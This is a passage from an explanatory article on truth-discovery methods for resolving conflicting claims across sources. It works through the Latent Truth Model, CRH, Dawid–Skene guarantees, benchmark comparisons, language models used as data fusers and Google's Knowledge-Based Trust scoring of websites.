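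The Latent Truth Model gives each source two rates. Its sensitivity is the probability that it includes a true fact, so 1 minus the sensitivity is its rate of omission. Its false-assertion rate is the probability that it includes a false one. The odds that a fact is true are then:

starting odds × (product of sensitivity/false-assertion rate over the sources that include it) × (product of (1 − sensitivity)/(1 − false-assertion rate) over the sources that omit it)

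Zhao and colleagues give an example with the cast of a Harry Potter film. IMDb lists Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint. Netflix lists only Radcliffe. An invented site, BadSource.com, lists Radcliffe, Watson and Johnny Depp, who was not in the film. Grint and Depp each appear on only one of the three sites, so no voting threshold can accept one and reject the other.

The two rates can separate them. Scoring the sites against the real cast, again with one imaginary answer of each kind, gives these rates:

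| Site | Sensitivity | False-assertion rate | Factor if it lists the actor | Factor if it omits the actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.80 | 0.33 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Netflix | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| BadSource.com | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

If the starting odds are even, Grint's odds become 2.4 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.6, a probability of 0.72, and Depp's become 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.24, a probability of 0.20. Netflix leaves out most of the cast, so its omission of an actor barely lowers the odds, while an omission by IMDb lowers them a lot.

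The model counts a missing name as a negative claim only if the source lists another name for the same film or book. Hulu, a fourth site in the example, lists nobody from the Harry Potter film, so the model counts no negative claims from it. When Zhao and colleagues removed negative claims, the model marked every candidate author and director in their two datasets as true.

When the sources' true reliability rates are unknown, the model has to infer them together with the facts. It can do this with Gibbs sampling, which starts by labeling each fact true or false at random. The model then goes through the facts repeatedly, redrawing each label according to the odds implied by the current labels of all the other facts. The estimated probability that a fact is true is the share of later rounds in which it is labeled true.

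If the model starts from purely random labels, it can end up with true and false swapped throughout, because the swapped labels can fit the claims just as well. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues built in the assumption that false assertions are rare. For the book data, they gave every source an imaginary record of 10 false assertions and 1,000 correct omissions, a far stronger assumption than the single imaginary answers above. They made no strong assumption about how often sources omit true claims, since incomplete lists are common.

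On data about film directors, the model estimated that IMDb includes 91% of the true directors and 10% of the false candidates, while Fandango, a ticket seller, includes 50% and 1%. A single reliability score would not show that IMDb is more complete but Fandango includes fewer false candidates.

### CRH and numeric claims

The models so far need special adjustments for numbers. A site that gives Everest's height as 8,848 metres is nearly right if the true height is 8,849, but a model that only checks for exact matches would count it as wrong. CRH (Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous data) avoids this by measuring how far each claim is from the truth. Li and colleagues describe the general approach, which chooses the weights w and the truths together so as to make this total as small as possible:

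sum over all sources and items of w(source) × d(claim, truth)

The distance d depends on the kind of item. For categories it can be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numbers it can be the squared difference. When the weights are fixed, the best answer is the category with the largest total weight of votes or, for numbers, the weighted average of the claims. When the truths are fixed, the program lowers the weights of sources whose claims are far from them. Alternating between these two steps produces the familiar loop.

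Suppose the three sources that gave the patient's height as 175, 176 and 185 cm have weights of 2, 2 and 0.5. The plain average is 178.7 cm, and the weighted average is 176.6 cm, which no source gave. Minimising absolute instead of squared differences would give the weighted median, 176 cm, which is less sensitive to a single extreme claim. Numeric errors also need rescaling before they are added to categorical ones, or an error of a few hundred metres would outweigh hundreds of wrong birthplaces.

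The weights need a constraint too, because setting them all to zero would make the total zero. One that works is to require the sum of e^(−w) over the sources to equal 1. A little calculus then gives:

w = −ln(the source's total distance ÷ all sources' total distance)

In the six-item example, A and B each differ from the majority once and the others each differ twice, so the total distance is 8. A and B each get a weight of ln 8 = 2.08, and the others each get ln 4 = 1.39. Item 6 is then tied at 4.16 on each side, and the program has to break the tie another way. This formula gives a source with four matches in six more weight than the log-odds formula does. It also needs smoothing, because a source that never differs from the estimated truths would again have infinite weight.

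### Choosing a model for the data

The table compares the basic versions of the five models.

| Model | Silence | Numbers | Several true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | ignored | only as categories | no, one true category per item |
| TruthFinder | ignored | close values support each other | no, but overlapping lists support each other |
| ACCU | ignored | exact matches only; an extension uses similarity | no, a whole list is one value |
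| Latent Truth Model | a "no" if the source lists other values for the item | exact matches only | yes |
| CRH | ignored | distance from the estimated truth | no, one truth per item |

Ignoring silence is reasonable when a source hasn't covered an item. According to the manual for the statistical language Stan, the Dawid–Skene likelihood includes only the labels that annotators gave. In CRH, however, a source with few claims will have a small total distance even if its claims are poor. Dividing each source's distance by its number of claims corrects this.

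The Latent Truth Model can accept several answers for an item, which is a drawback when only one is true. Because it judges each answer separately, it may mark two birthplaces as true, or none. ACCU assumes that each item has exactly one true answer, so it works better for birthplaces but worse for casts and authors.

None of the five basic models handles reliability that varies by topic. Dawid and Skene's error rates depend on the true answer, so they can show that an annotator misses serious cases, but not that she is better at judging hearts than lungs. Zhao and colleagues fit their model separately to each type of fact, so they can rate a bookseller as reliable on authors but unreliable on publishers. They also suggest grouping the items, since a site might be accurate about horror films but not dramas. Li and colleagues describe other methods that let reliability vary by topic, such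 as treating one website as several sources or learning the topics of questions along with the answers.

Splitting a site's score by topic leaves less evidence for each score. A site with 200 claims spread evenly over 20 topics has ten claims per topic, and a run of luck could easily make it look excellent on one of them. One compromise is to start each topic score at the site's overall score and adjust it using the claims on that topic. Another method, CATD, computes a confidence interval for each source's reliability, which prevents a source with two or three claims from being trusted as much as one with a long record.

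Items also differ in difficulty. A source that answers only easy questions will look more reliable than one that attempts hard ones, even if it is less accurate on the same questions. The 3-Estimates method attributes an error partly to the source and partly to the item. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid and Skene's model similarly by adding separate terms for how hard an item is, how well it distinguishes good annotators from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess.

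## How can such a method be right without an answer key?

A truth discovery program uses only information about which sources agree with one another. It can work out how reliable each source is from this information if it also makes some assumptions that the claims can't confirm.

### The flip ambiguity

In the six-item example, the program marked yes as the true answer to every item, which made A and B always right and C, D and E right half the time. If every true answer were no instead, A and B would always be wrong, and the other three would still be right half the time. Both accounts fit the table of answers equally well.

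The same is true of any set of yes/no claims if yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Reversing every true answer and replacing each reliability A with 1 − A leaves the probability of the claims unchanged. Take an item on which one source answers yes and another answers no. The first term in each sum is for a true answer of yes, and the second is for a true answer of no:

reliabilities 0.9 and 0.8: (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.13

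reliabilities 0.1 and 0.2: (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.13

The two terms have only changed places. Collecting more claims doesn't help, because the same swap happens on every item.

The usual way to choose between the two solutions is to assume that sources are better than chance. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, assume this only of the average source. If the average estimated reliability is one half or less, their program reverses all the answers. *Embroid* (2023) makes the stronger assumption that every source is better than chance. A single checked answer is also often enough to choose, because the two solutions disagree on every item.

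If most sources are worse than chance, the assumption leads to the wrong solution. Waguih and Berti-Équille simulated 50 sources, 80% of them always wrong and the rest always right. When the items had few different answers, most of their twelve methods did worse than random guessing. The methods did better when there were more wrong answers to choose from, because the bad sources then agreed with one another less often. But when Fang, Sheng and colleagues (2017) ran twelve methods on similar data with up to 20 answers per item in *From Appearance to Essence*, one method was right 96% of the time and none of the others exceeded 42%.

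### Three independent sources are enough

If the sources err independently, we can work out their reliabilities from how often they agree. We write yes as +1 and no as −1, and assume that half of the true answers are yes and that each source is equally reliable whether the true answer is yes or no. For a source with accuracy A, we define a = 2A − 1, which is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a guesser and −1 for a source that is always wrong. It is also the average product of the source's answer and the true answer, because that product is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong.

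Without an answer key, nobody can compute that average directly. But the truth multiplied by itself is always 1, so it disappears when we multiply two sources together:

(answer 1 × truth) × (answer 2 × truth) = answer 1 × answer 2

If the errors are conditionally independent, the average of the left side is a₁ × a₂. The average of the right side is the share of items on which the two sources agree minus the share on which they disagree, which can be counted without an answer key. Three sources give three such equations, one for each pair, and *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) solves them for the three unknowns.

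Suppose the reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but the program doesn't know this. It observes:

sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items: a₁a₂ = 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48

sources 1 and 3 agree on 66%: a₁a₃ = 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32

sources 2 and 3 agree on 62%: a₂a₃ = 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves a₁ squared:

a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8

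So the first source has a reliability of 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.4, which correspond to reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The flip ambiguity appears again here, because the square root could also be −0.8, which would make the reliabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

Two sources would not be enough, because a product of 0.48 could come from reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 or from 0.98 and 0.75. With four or more sources, each one belongs to several trios, and Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of the resulting estimates of its reliability. If these estimates differ by more than chance would explain, some sources are probably not independent.

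The FlyingSquid software combines noisy labels from crowd workers, rules of thumb and other models into training data for AI. On simple tasks, it learned the sources' reliabilities an average of 170 times faster than earlier software. It can handle dependent sources, but someone has to specify the dependencies or estimate them separately.

All three sources must be informative. If the third one guesses at random, a₃ is zero and the formula for a₁ becomes 0 ÷ 0. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves a general version of this for yes/no labels. No matter how a program estimates the reliabilities, its worst-case error depends on how reliable the three most informative sources are and on the average reliability of all the sources.

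### Guarantees for Dawid–Skene

The Dawid–Skene method uses the same patterns of agreement, but EM may settle on the wrong peak of the likelihood. Gao and Zhou proved that a modified version finds good answers under certain conditions. Each source has a single reliability score, and the program keeps these scores away from 0 and 1. If there are n sources and v is the average of their a², the average error in the answers is, with high probability, at most:

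e^(−nv/2)

The error therefore falls exponentially as sources of the same quality join. The proof assumes large numbers of sources and items, and its main conditions are:

- The sources err independently, and each is equally reliable on every item.
- Every source answers every item, and the number of items m is at least n² × ln m. For 100 sources, this means more than 100,000 items.
- The sources are informative enough as a group, with nv at least ln m + ln n.
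- Yes and no are not equally common among the true answers.
- The average reliability is slightly above one half, which settles the flip.

The condition about yes and no comes from the way the program chooses its starting point. If 80% of the true answers are yes, a perfect source says yes 80% of the time and a guesser 50%, so the program can estimate reliability from how often each source says yes. If the true answers are evenly split, both say yes half the time, and the program can't distinguish them this way. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gets its starting estimate from linear algebra instead, and its proof also covers items with more than two possible answers.

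EM may still work when these conditions fail, but then the proof doesn't apply. Web data rarely meets the conditions, because few websites cover the same items and many copy from one another.

When its assumptions hold, Dawid–Skene can do much better than a majority vote. Suppose each item has two possible answers, and 10 of 100 sources are always right while the other 90 guess at random. A majority vote gets about 15% of the items wrong, because sometimes enough guessers pick the wrong answer to outvote everyone else. Dawid–Skene can pick out the ten experts because they always agree with one another, while every other pair agrees half the time.

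Gao and Zhou also give an example in which majority voting does better. Half of the sources are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the opposite. If 100 of 10,000 items are rare, the specialists in rare items have an overall reliability of 0.503 and a log-odds weight of 0.01. The other sources have a reliability of 0.797 and a weight of 1.37. On the rare items, the program relies almost entirely on the sources that are guessing. A majority vote gives the specialists equal weight and usually gets these items right.

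### Why sparse sources are hard to score

Under their conditions, Gao and Zhou found that a source's estimated reliability is about as precise as if someone had graded it with an answer key. The standard error is roughly:

√(A(1 − A)/m)

For a source of reliability 0.8, the standard error is 0.004 with 10,000 items but 0.11 with 14. Waguih and Berti-Équille used a biographical dataset with 771,132 sources, which averaged 14 claims each. In their dataset on city populations, one source made more than half of the claims, and the other 4,263 averaged fewer than six each. At least 83% of the items in that dataset had only one claim, so there was nothing to compare it with.

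Small samples can also produce impossible results. In the three-source example, suppose sources 2 and 3 share only 25 items. We would expect them to agree on 15 or 16, but they could easily agree on 14. Their product would then be 0.12 instead of 0.24, and a₁ would be 1.13, which corresponds to a reliability of 1.07.

### How the methods compare on real data

Li, Dong and colleagues ran majority voting and 15 other methods on one day of their stock and flight data. Voting had a precision (the share of chosen answers that matched the reference answers) of 0.908 on stocks and 0.864 on flights. Five methods beat it on stocks and four on flights, but none beat it on both. The best method on flights, an extension of ACCU that discounts copied claims, reached 0.943 there but only 0.892 on stocks. When results were averaged over a month, two methods beat voting on both data sets. These two methods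 score each site separately for each kind of fact.

Most of the trouble came from estimating the reliabilities. When Li, Dong and colleagues supplied reliabilities measured against the reference answers, all 15 methods beat voting on both datasets. This test somewhat favors the methods, because the researchers graded the results against the same reference answers. Using more sites didn't always help. When the researchers added sites in order of quality, results were best with five stock sites and nine flight sites.

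Waguih and Berti-Équille compared voting against twelve other methods on five datasets and found that a different method performed best on each. The table gives the precision of voting and of the best and worst of the other methods.

| Data | Sources | Voting | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 877 | 0.980 | 3-Estimates, 0.994 | Latent Truth Model, 0.855 |
| Flights | 38 | 0.821 | ACCU, 0.911 | SimpleLCA, 0.680 |
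| Weather | 16 | 0.631 | TruthFinder, 0.644 | AccuSim, 0.508 |
| City populations | 4,264 | 0.821 | ACCU without copy detection, 0.854 | 2-Estimates, 0.678 |
| Biographies | 771,132 | 0.707 | 2-Estimates, 0.709 | Cosine, 0.704 |

The table leaves out one perfect score on the book data, from a method called MLE. MLE's specificity, the share of false claims it rejected, was zero, so the score doesn't show that it can recognise a false claim.

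Except on flights, the gains over voting are small. On city populations, the best method got ten more of the 301 answers right than voting did. Choosing the wrong method can lose more accuracy than choosing the best one gains. 2-Estimates came first on biographies but was 14 percentage points below voting on city populations.

No method works best on all data because each relies on assumptions that suit only some of it. AccuSim, a version of ACCU, counts similar values as support for each other. This helped on stock prices, but weather readings are so alike that wrong values gained support too. Copy detection helped on flights, where groups of inaccurate sites shared their data. It hurt results on stocks because the program treated nearly identical correct numbers as shared errors.

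Fang and colleagues suggest a way to choose a method without reference answers. They treat each method's answers as a hypothesis about the truth. Their program scores every source against those answers, then calculates how probable the observed claims would be if the hypothesis were true. The method whose answers make the claims most probable ranks first.

In the six-item example, if every true answer is yes, A and B have reliability 1 and the others 1/2, and the probability of the table is (1/2)¹⁸, or about 3.8 in a million. If the majority is right about item 6, A and B have reliability 5/6 and the others 4/6, and the probability is about 80 times smaller. The correct answers therefore rank above the majority's. But if every true answer is no, the probability is again (1/2)¹⁸, so the ranking can't separate the correct answers from their opposites.

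In simulations where 80% of sources were right only 20% of the time, Fang and colleagues' ranking of the methods was as close to the true order as a ranking based on checked answers for 40% of the items. When the sources' accuracy was random or most sources always gave false answers, the ranking was far from the true order but still identified the best method. It also assumes that sources are independent, so a widely copied error can distort the ranking in the same way that it distorts the methods' results.

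### Language models as data fusers

A language model can attempt truth discovery, also called data fusion, directly. In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) gave models the conflicting claims about one book, film or flight at a time and asked for the correct values. They compared the results with four traditional methods, including majority voting and the Latent Truth Model. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of chosen values that are right with the share of right values that the method found.

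| Data | Best traditional method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Film directors | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Flights | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.34 |

The figures for GPT-4o-mini are biased upward because they come from the best of 16 prompts, chosen by their scores on the same data. The other models used the prompts that had worked best for GPT-4o-mini. Claude's low score on flights came mostly from values it left out, since 77% of the values it did give were right. Prompt wording also affected the scores. On the book data, prompts that used general terms such as "entity" instead of "book" scored between 0.38 and 0.53, below majority voting at 0.58.

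Each prompt covered only one book, film or flight, so the model couldn't learn from other items which sources were reliable, and its advantage must have come from something else. Part of it probably came from handling differences in formatting, since a language model can recognise that "J.R.R. Tolkien" and "John Ronald Reuel Tolkien" are the same author. Kucuk and colleagues note that differences in how sites wrote times held back the traditional methods on flights.

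Background knowledge may also have helped. When the researchers replaced the flight numbers with arbitrary ones, the best score fell only from 0.912 to 0.905, so the model wasn't relying much on memorised timetables. But it could still see the website names, and the sample prompt includes American Airlines' own site. The reference answers for this dataset came from airline websites, so a model that favoured the airline's site would score well without comparing the other claims.

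### Agreement and truth

All the traditional methods look for a hidden answer to each item that would explain why the sources agree. That answer is usually the truth, but it can also be a popular belief.

The capital of Australia is Canberra, but suppose many people think it is Sydney. If eleven sources each have only a 0.3 chance of correctly answering "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", and none has copied from another, their majority will be wrong 92.2% of the time. Adding more sources like them would make the majority wrong even more often.

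A weighted vote can correct the mistake if the sources that answer "Canberra" are also more accurate on other items, as A and B were in the six-item example. If otherwise reliable sources share the misconception, weighting won't correct it, and the sources that answered correctly will be rated less reliable.

The three-source formula has the same weakness. Suppose popular belief is right on 90% of items, and three sources independently match it on 90%, 80% and 70% of items, whether or not that belief is true. The pairs of sources will agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, as before, and the formula will again return 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But these figures measure how well the sources report popular belief, and their true reliabilities are 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66. Adding a fourth source of the same kind and comparing trios would not reveal the problem, because the sources are independent given the popular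 belief.

Li, Dong and colleagues examined 20 mistakes that the best method made on real flight data. In seven of them, more than half of the sites gave the wrong value, and at most three other sites agreed with the airline. Accurate reliability estimates for the sites would have corrected ten of the 20. Across both datasets, they found no strong evidence for the reference answer in about 40% of the mistakes.

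The reference answers can themselves be a consensus, as with the stock data, or a single source's opinion, as with the weather data, where they came from AccuWeather. Waguih and Berti-Équille questioned AccuWeather's authority after finding that the methods' low scores on the weather data resembled those from a simulation in which sources were right only 35% of the time.

Telling a shared misconception from the truth requires evidence from outside the conflicting claims. A language model's background knowledge may not provide that evidence, because the model could have learned the same misconception from the web. Li, Dong and colleagues suggested starting the loop with source reliabilities measured on a sample of items, and Google later took starting values from Freebase, a public database of facts.

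## How did Google score websites by their facts?

Search engines have traditionally judged web pages by outside signals such as PageRank, Google's measure of how many links point to a page and how important the linking pages are. Links mostly show popularity. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper from a team at Google, proposed judging a source by the facts it states instead. The team gave pages and whole websites a score, called Knowledge-Based Trust (KBT), based on their estimated accuracy. A source that states few facts is not penalized as long as those facts are right.

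The method uses the same loop as other truth discovery programs, but a program first has to read the claims off web pages, and it often misreads them. The bookshop and flight data in earlier sections were already in tables, so they didn't need this step.

### Turning pages into claims

The claims came from Knowledge Vault, a Google project that collected facts automatically. Programs called extractors turned web content into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The subject and predicate together form the data item, and the object is the value claimed for it. The list of possible subjects and predicates came from Freebase, whose facts people had checked by hand. Freebase had large gaps, including missing birthplaces for 71% of the people in it (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014, *Knowledge Vault*).

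The extractors that read text learned from facts already in Freebase. To learn how writers express marriage, for example, an extractor took couples from Freebase, found sentences that mentioned both spouses, and looked for recurring patterns. It then searched for the same patterns around other pairs of names. Other extractors used a page's layout, its tables, or labels that webmasters had added for machines to read.

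An extractor has to find the words that state a fact, identify the person or thing they refer to, and choose the right predicate. Each step can go wrong. For example, extractors confused the Broadway show *Les Misérables* with the novel, and mistook a book's author for its editor.

These mistakes far outnumbered the websites' own. In *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) studied 1.6 billion triples from 12 extractors and estimated that only about 30% were correct. The extractors' accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.78. The researchers checked 25 false triples by hand and found only one where the web page itself stated the falsehood. The sample is small, but it suggests that a website scored on its raw triples would lose marks mainly because of extraction errors.

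Counting how often a triple turned up didn't solve the problem, because one extractor can make the same mistake on thousands of pages. Even triples supported by 1,000 combinations of page and extractor were right only about 75% of the time.

Knowledge Vault reduced the noise by also estimating how plausible each triple was, given what Freebase already contained. For instance, the extractors found only indirect evidence that the ice hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and gave the claim a probability of 0.14. Freebase recorded that he was born and raised in Madison, which raised the probability to 0.61. Across the whole collection, this check increased the number of triples with a probability above 0.9 from about 100 million to 271 million, a third of them new to Freebase. As with intelligence reports, though, a plausibility check gives less support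 to true facts that are surprising.

### Eight pages and five extractors

Dong and colleagues illustrate the trust problem with the example of Barack Obama's nationality, using eight web pages and five extractors. Wrong extractions are in italics.

| Page | Value on the page | Extractor 1 | Extractor 2 | Extractor 3 | Extractor 4 | Extractor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USA | USA | USA | USA | USA | *Kenya* |
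| 2 | USA | USA | USA | USA | *N. America* | – |
| 3 | USA | USA | – | USA | *N. America* | – |
| 4 | USA | USA | – | USA | *Kenya* | – |
| 5 | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya |
| 6 | Kenya | Kenya | – | Kenya | *USA* | – |
| 7 | none | – | – | *Kenya* | – | *Kenya* |
| 8 | none | – | – | – | – | *Kenya* |

The team's earlier method, the single-layer ACCU model, treated every pair of page and extractor as a separate source. This gives USA and Kenya 12 sources each, but five of the 12 readings of Kenya are extraction errors, compared with one of the 12 readings of USA. Four pages actually give USA as the answer, and two give Kenya.

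### Separating misreadings from false claims

The new model has two layers of unknowns: what each page states, and which value is true. It also estimates each page's accuracy, A, and each extractor's precision, P, and recall, R. Precision is the share of the extractor's results that the pages state, and recall is the share of stated facts that it extracts. Extractor 4 made six extractions, two of them correct, and the pages contain six statements, so its precision and recall are both 2/6.

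From these figures, the program calculates Q, the probability that the extractor returns a value that isn't on the page:

Q = γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − P)/P × R

Here γ is the probability, before any extraction, that a page states a given value. With γ set to 0.25, extractor 4 has a Q of 0.22.

The program first works out what each page states. If an extractor returns a value, the program adds ln(R/Q) to the evidence that the value is on the page. If the extractor doesn't return it, the program adds ln((1 − R)/(1 − Q)), which is usually negative. Here R is the probability that the extractor returns a value when it is on the page, and Q is the probability that it returns the value when it isn't.

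| Extractor | R | Q | Vote if it returns the value | Vote if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 2.8 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

If the odds start even and the extractors err independently, the votes simply add up:

page 1 states USA: 4.6 + 3.9 + 2.8 + 0.4 + 0 = 11.7, a probability of almost 1

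page 1 states Kenya: −4.6 − 0.7 − 4.5 − 0.15 + 0 = −9.95, a probability of almost 0

page 7 states Kenya: −4.6 − 0.7 + 2.8 − 0.15 + 0 = −2.65, a probability of 0.07

Two extractors reported Kenya on page 7. But one of them, extractor 5, is as likely to return a value that is absent from a page as one that is present, so its result is not evidence that the page says Kenya. Extractor 1, which almost never misses a stated fact, found no value on the page.

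Next, the program estimates the true value. A page's vote for a value is its ACCU weight, ln(nA/(1 − A)), multiplied by the probability that the page states that value. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible false values, each full vote is 2.7. USA gets 10.8 from four pages and Kenya gets 5.4 from two, ignoring the small contribution from page 7. The probability that USA is the true value is then 0.995.

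The program can now score the pages:

A = (sum of P(page states the value) × P(value is true)) ÷ (sum of P(page states the value))

Both sums run over all the values that any extractor returned for the page. Page 1 gets credit for USA, and the misread value, Kenya, barely affects its score because that value's weight is almost zero. Pages 5 and 6 actually state Kenya, so their scores fall.

Finally, the program updates its estimates of each extractor's precision and recall. The new precision is the average probability that the pages state the facts the extractor found on them. The new recall is the sum of those probabilities divided by the estimated number of facts that the pages state. The program then repeats the steps. From the third round, it also uses its estimates of truth and accuracy to revise the starting odds in the first step, which lowers the probability that page 7 states Kenya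 from 0.07 to about 0.04.

The votes in the example depend on knowing how good each extractor is. In practice, the program starts every extractor with R = 0.8 and Q = 0.2 and every source with A = 0.8. It then has to estimate the differences from the data.

Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated data, with ten sources of accuracy 0.7 and varying numbers of extractors. The two-layer model had smaller errors than the single-layer one throughout. As they added extractors, the single-layer model's estimates of source accuracy got worse, while the two-layer model's stayed about the same. They could compare estimated accuracies with true ones only in these simulations, where the errors were random, much as the model assumes. Real extractors often share components for identifying people and things, so several of them can make the same mistake, which the model would attribute to the page.

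### How large should a source be?

Most pages offer too little evidence to be scored individually, although page scores would be more precise than one score for a whole website. In the team's data, 74% of pages yielded fewer than five triples. When a source has a single uncontested triple, the loop can leave its score at the starting value of 0.8, because the triple gets a probability of 0.8 and averaging over that one triple gives the source 0.8 again.

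The program therefore adjusts the size of its sources. It starts with the triples for one predicate on one page, such as the birth dates on a page of biographies. If there are fewer than five, it merges them with triples for the same predicate from the rest of the website. If there are still too few, it also merges triples for different predicates across the website. It randomly splits any source with more than 10,000 triples. Splitting is only for speed, and it halved the running time.

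Suppose a website has 1,000 pages with one triple each, all for different predicates, and each source should contain between 5 and 500 triples. Merging by predicate still leaves one triple per source. Merging the whole site gives one source of 1,000 triples, which the program splits into two sources of 500.

Merging assumes that the combined pages are about equally accurate. On a forum, it would give careful and careless contributors the same score. Dong and colleagues grouped pages by website in their earlier study. The higher probabilities became more accurate, but the middle ones became less accurate, partly because pages on the same site differ.

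### How well did it work?

The main test used 2.8 billion triples that 16 extractors had taken from more than two billion pages by July 2014. Nobody could check them all, so the researchers compared them with Freebase. They counted a triple as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase had only other values for the same data item. If Freebase had no value, they left the triple out of the test. They also counted impossible triples as false, such as one giving an athlete's weight as over 1,000 pounds. These rules labelled 1.3 billion triples, 11.5% of them as true.

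The table shows each model's area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranked true triples above false ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one would score about 0.115. In the last column, each source's starting accuracy was the share of its labelled triples that were true.

| Model | Default starting values | Starting values from Freebase |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | 0.454 | 0.630 |
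| Two-layer | 0.439 | 0.693 |
| Two-layer, with merging and splitting | 0.449 | 0.631 |

With default values, the two-layer model ranked triples slightly worse than the single-layer model, although its probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. It ranked them better only with the Freebase values, which helped every model far more than adding the second layer did.

Some of that gain may be an artefact. Dong and colleagues don't describe holding back any labels for testing. A source with one labelled triple would start with an accuracy of 1 or 0, depending on whether Freebase contained that triple, and the test would then include that same triple. In the earlier fusion study, the team attributed part of a similar gain to this kind of overfitting. Overfitting might also explain why merging small sources lowered the score from 0.693 to 0.631. The team explains the drop differently,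 saying that good starting values help most when a source has little other data.

Freebase's labels were also sometimes wrong. Dong and colleagues looked at 20 triples that Freebase labelled false but their program had given a probability of 1, and found that ten were correct. Some were additional values that Freebase lacked, and others were more or less specific than Freebase's answer, such as "New York City" instead of "USA". In their Knowledge Vault study, human raters checked a sample of triples. The probability that the system ranked a true triple above a false one was 0.959 by the Freebase labels but 0.869 by the raters' judgements.

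### Comparing KBT with PageRank

The program could score a page or website only if it seemed to have correctly extracted at least five triples from it. About 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites qualified, less than 6% of the pages and 22% of the sites. Just over half of the scored sites had a KBT above 0.8. The most common score was 0.8, which was also the default starting value, so some sites may have had too little evidence to move their scores far from it.

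In a random sample of 2,000 websites, KBT and PageRank were almost unrelated. To check whether high KBT scores were deserved, Dong and colleagues sampled 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and checked ten triples from each. A site passed if at least nine triples were true, at least nine correctly extracted, and at least nine relevant to the site's main topics, and if the facts weren't trivial.

Of the 100 sites, 85 passed. Twelve failed for trivial facts, two for irrelevant ones and two for extraction errors; one site failed for two of these reasons. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so KBT had found many accurate sites that few others linked to. The check covered only triples that used each site's three main predicates and that the program had extracted with fairly high confidence, so it doesn't show how accurate the rest of the site was.

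The evidence about low scores is weaker. The researchers found that 15 popular celebrity gossip sites were all in the bottom half by KBT, although 14 of them were in the top 15% by PageRank. But more than half of all scored sites were above 0.8, so a site in the bottom half could still have a score of 0.8. The researchers also noticed that forums often scored poorly, and gave the example of a Yahoo Answers page claiming that Catherine Zeta-Jones, who was born in Wales, came from New Zealand. They didn't report checking a random sample of low-scoring sites, so the share that deserved their scores is unknown.

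### What the score leaves out

KBT measures accuracy only on facts that fit Freebase's predicates. A health website could get a high score for correctly listing the birthplaces of famous doctors while giving dangerous advice about vaccines. Trivial facts can also inflate a score. The researchers describe a kind of site where most of the extracted facts state that a Hindi film is in Hindi. They suggest giving less weight to such facts and ignoring those outside a site's main topics.

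Like ACCU, the model allows only one true value per data item, though about three quarters of the items in the fusion study could have several. A site that correctly names a celebrity's second child may therefore get a lower score because other sites name only the first. Facts that change over time are also a problem. Knowledge Vault could not record that Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive until 2011 and Larry Page was afterwards, so an old page could look inaccurate for a statement that was true when written.

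Finally, the model treats websites as independent, because the team couldn't run copy detection on billions of sources.

### Did Google use it to rank websites?

The available statements from Google don't indicate that it used KBT in search rankings or products. In March 2015, Google's John Mueller said that KBT was only a research paper and that Google wasn't using it in its rankings, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2015). A spokesperson told Communications of the ACM, for its article *True or False?*, that the company had no specific plans to use it in products.

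Later statements are about accuracy in general and are less consistent. In *How Google Fights Disinformation*, Google (2019) wrote that its ranking system looks for signs of expertise, authority and trustworthiness, and doesn't identify whether content is factually accurate. Danny Sullivan of Google said much the same that year. A month later, his colleague Gary Illyes answered yes when asked whether accuracy affected ranking, at least for topics such as health and money, according to Search Engine Roundtable. But Illyes then talked about reputable sources, so he and Sullivan may have been describing the same signals.

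In August 2022, Google announced a method closer to KBT. For some searches, Google shows a short answer in large type above an extract from a web page. It was now using a language model called MUM to check whether other high-quality sources agreed with that answer. Google's method checks a single answer, whereas KBT scores the whole website, and Google must already have identified the high-quality sources by other means. In 2024, Sullivan said Google had systems that try to detect reliable information, and he mentioned consensus about facts, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Does Google Search Know What Is Reliable Information* (2024).

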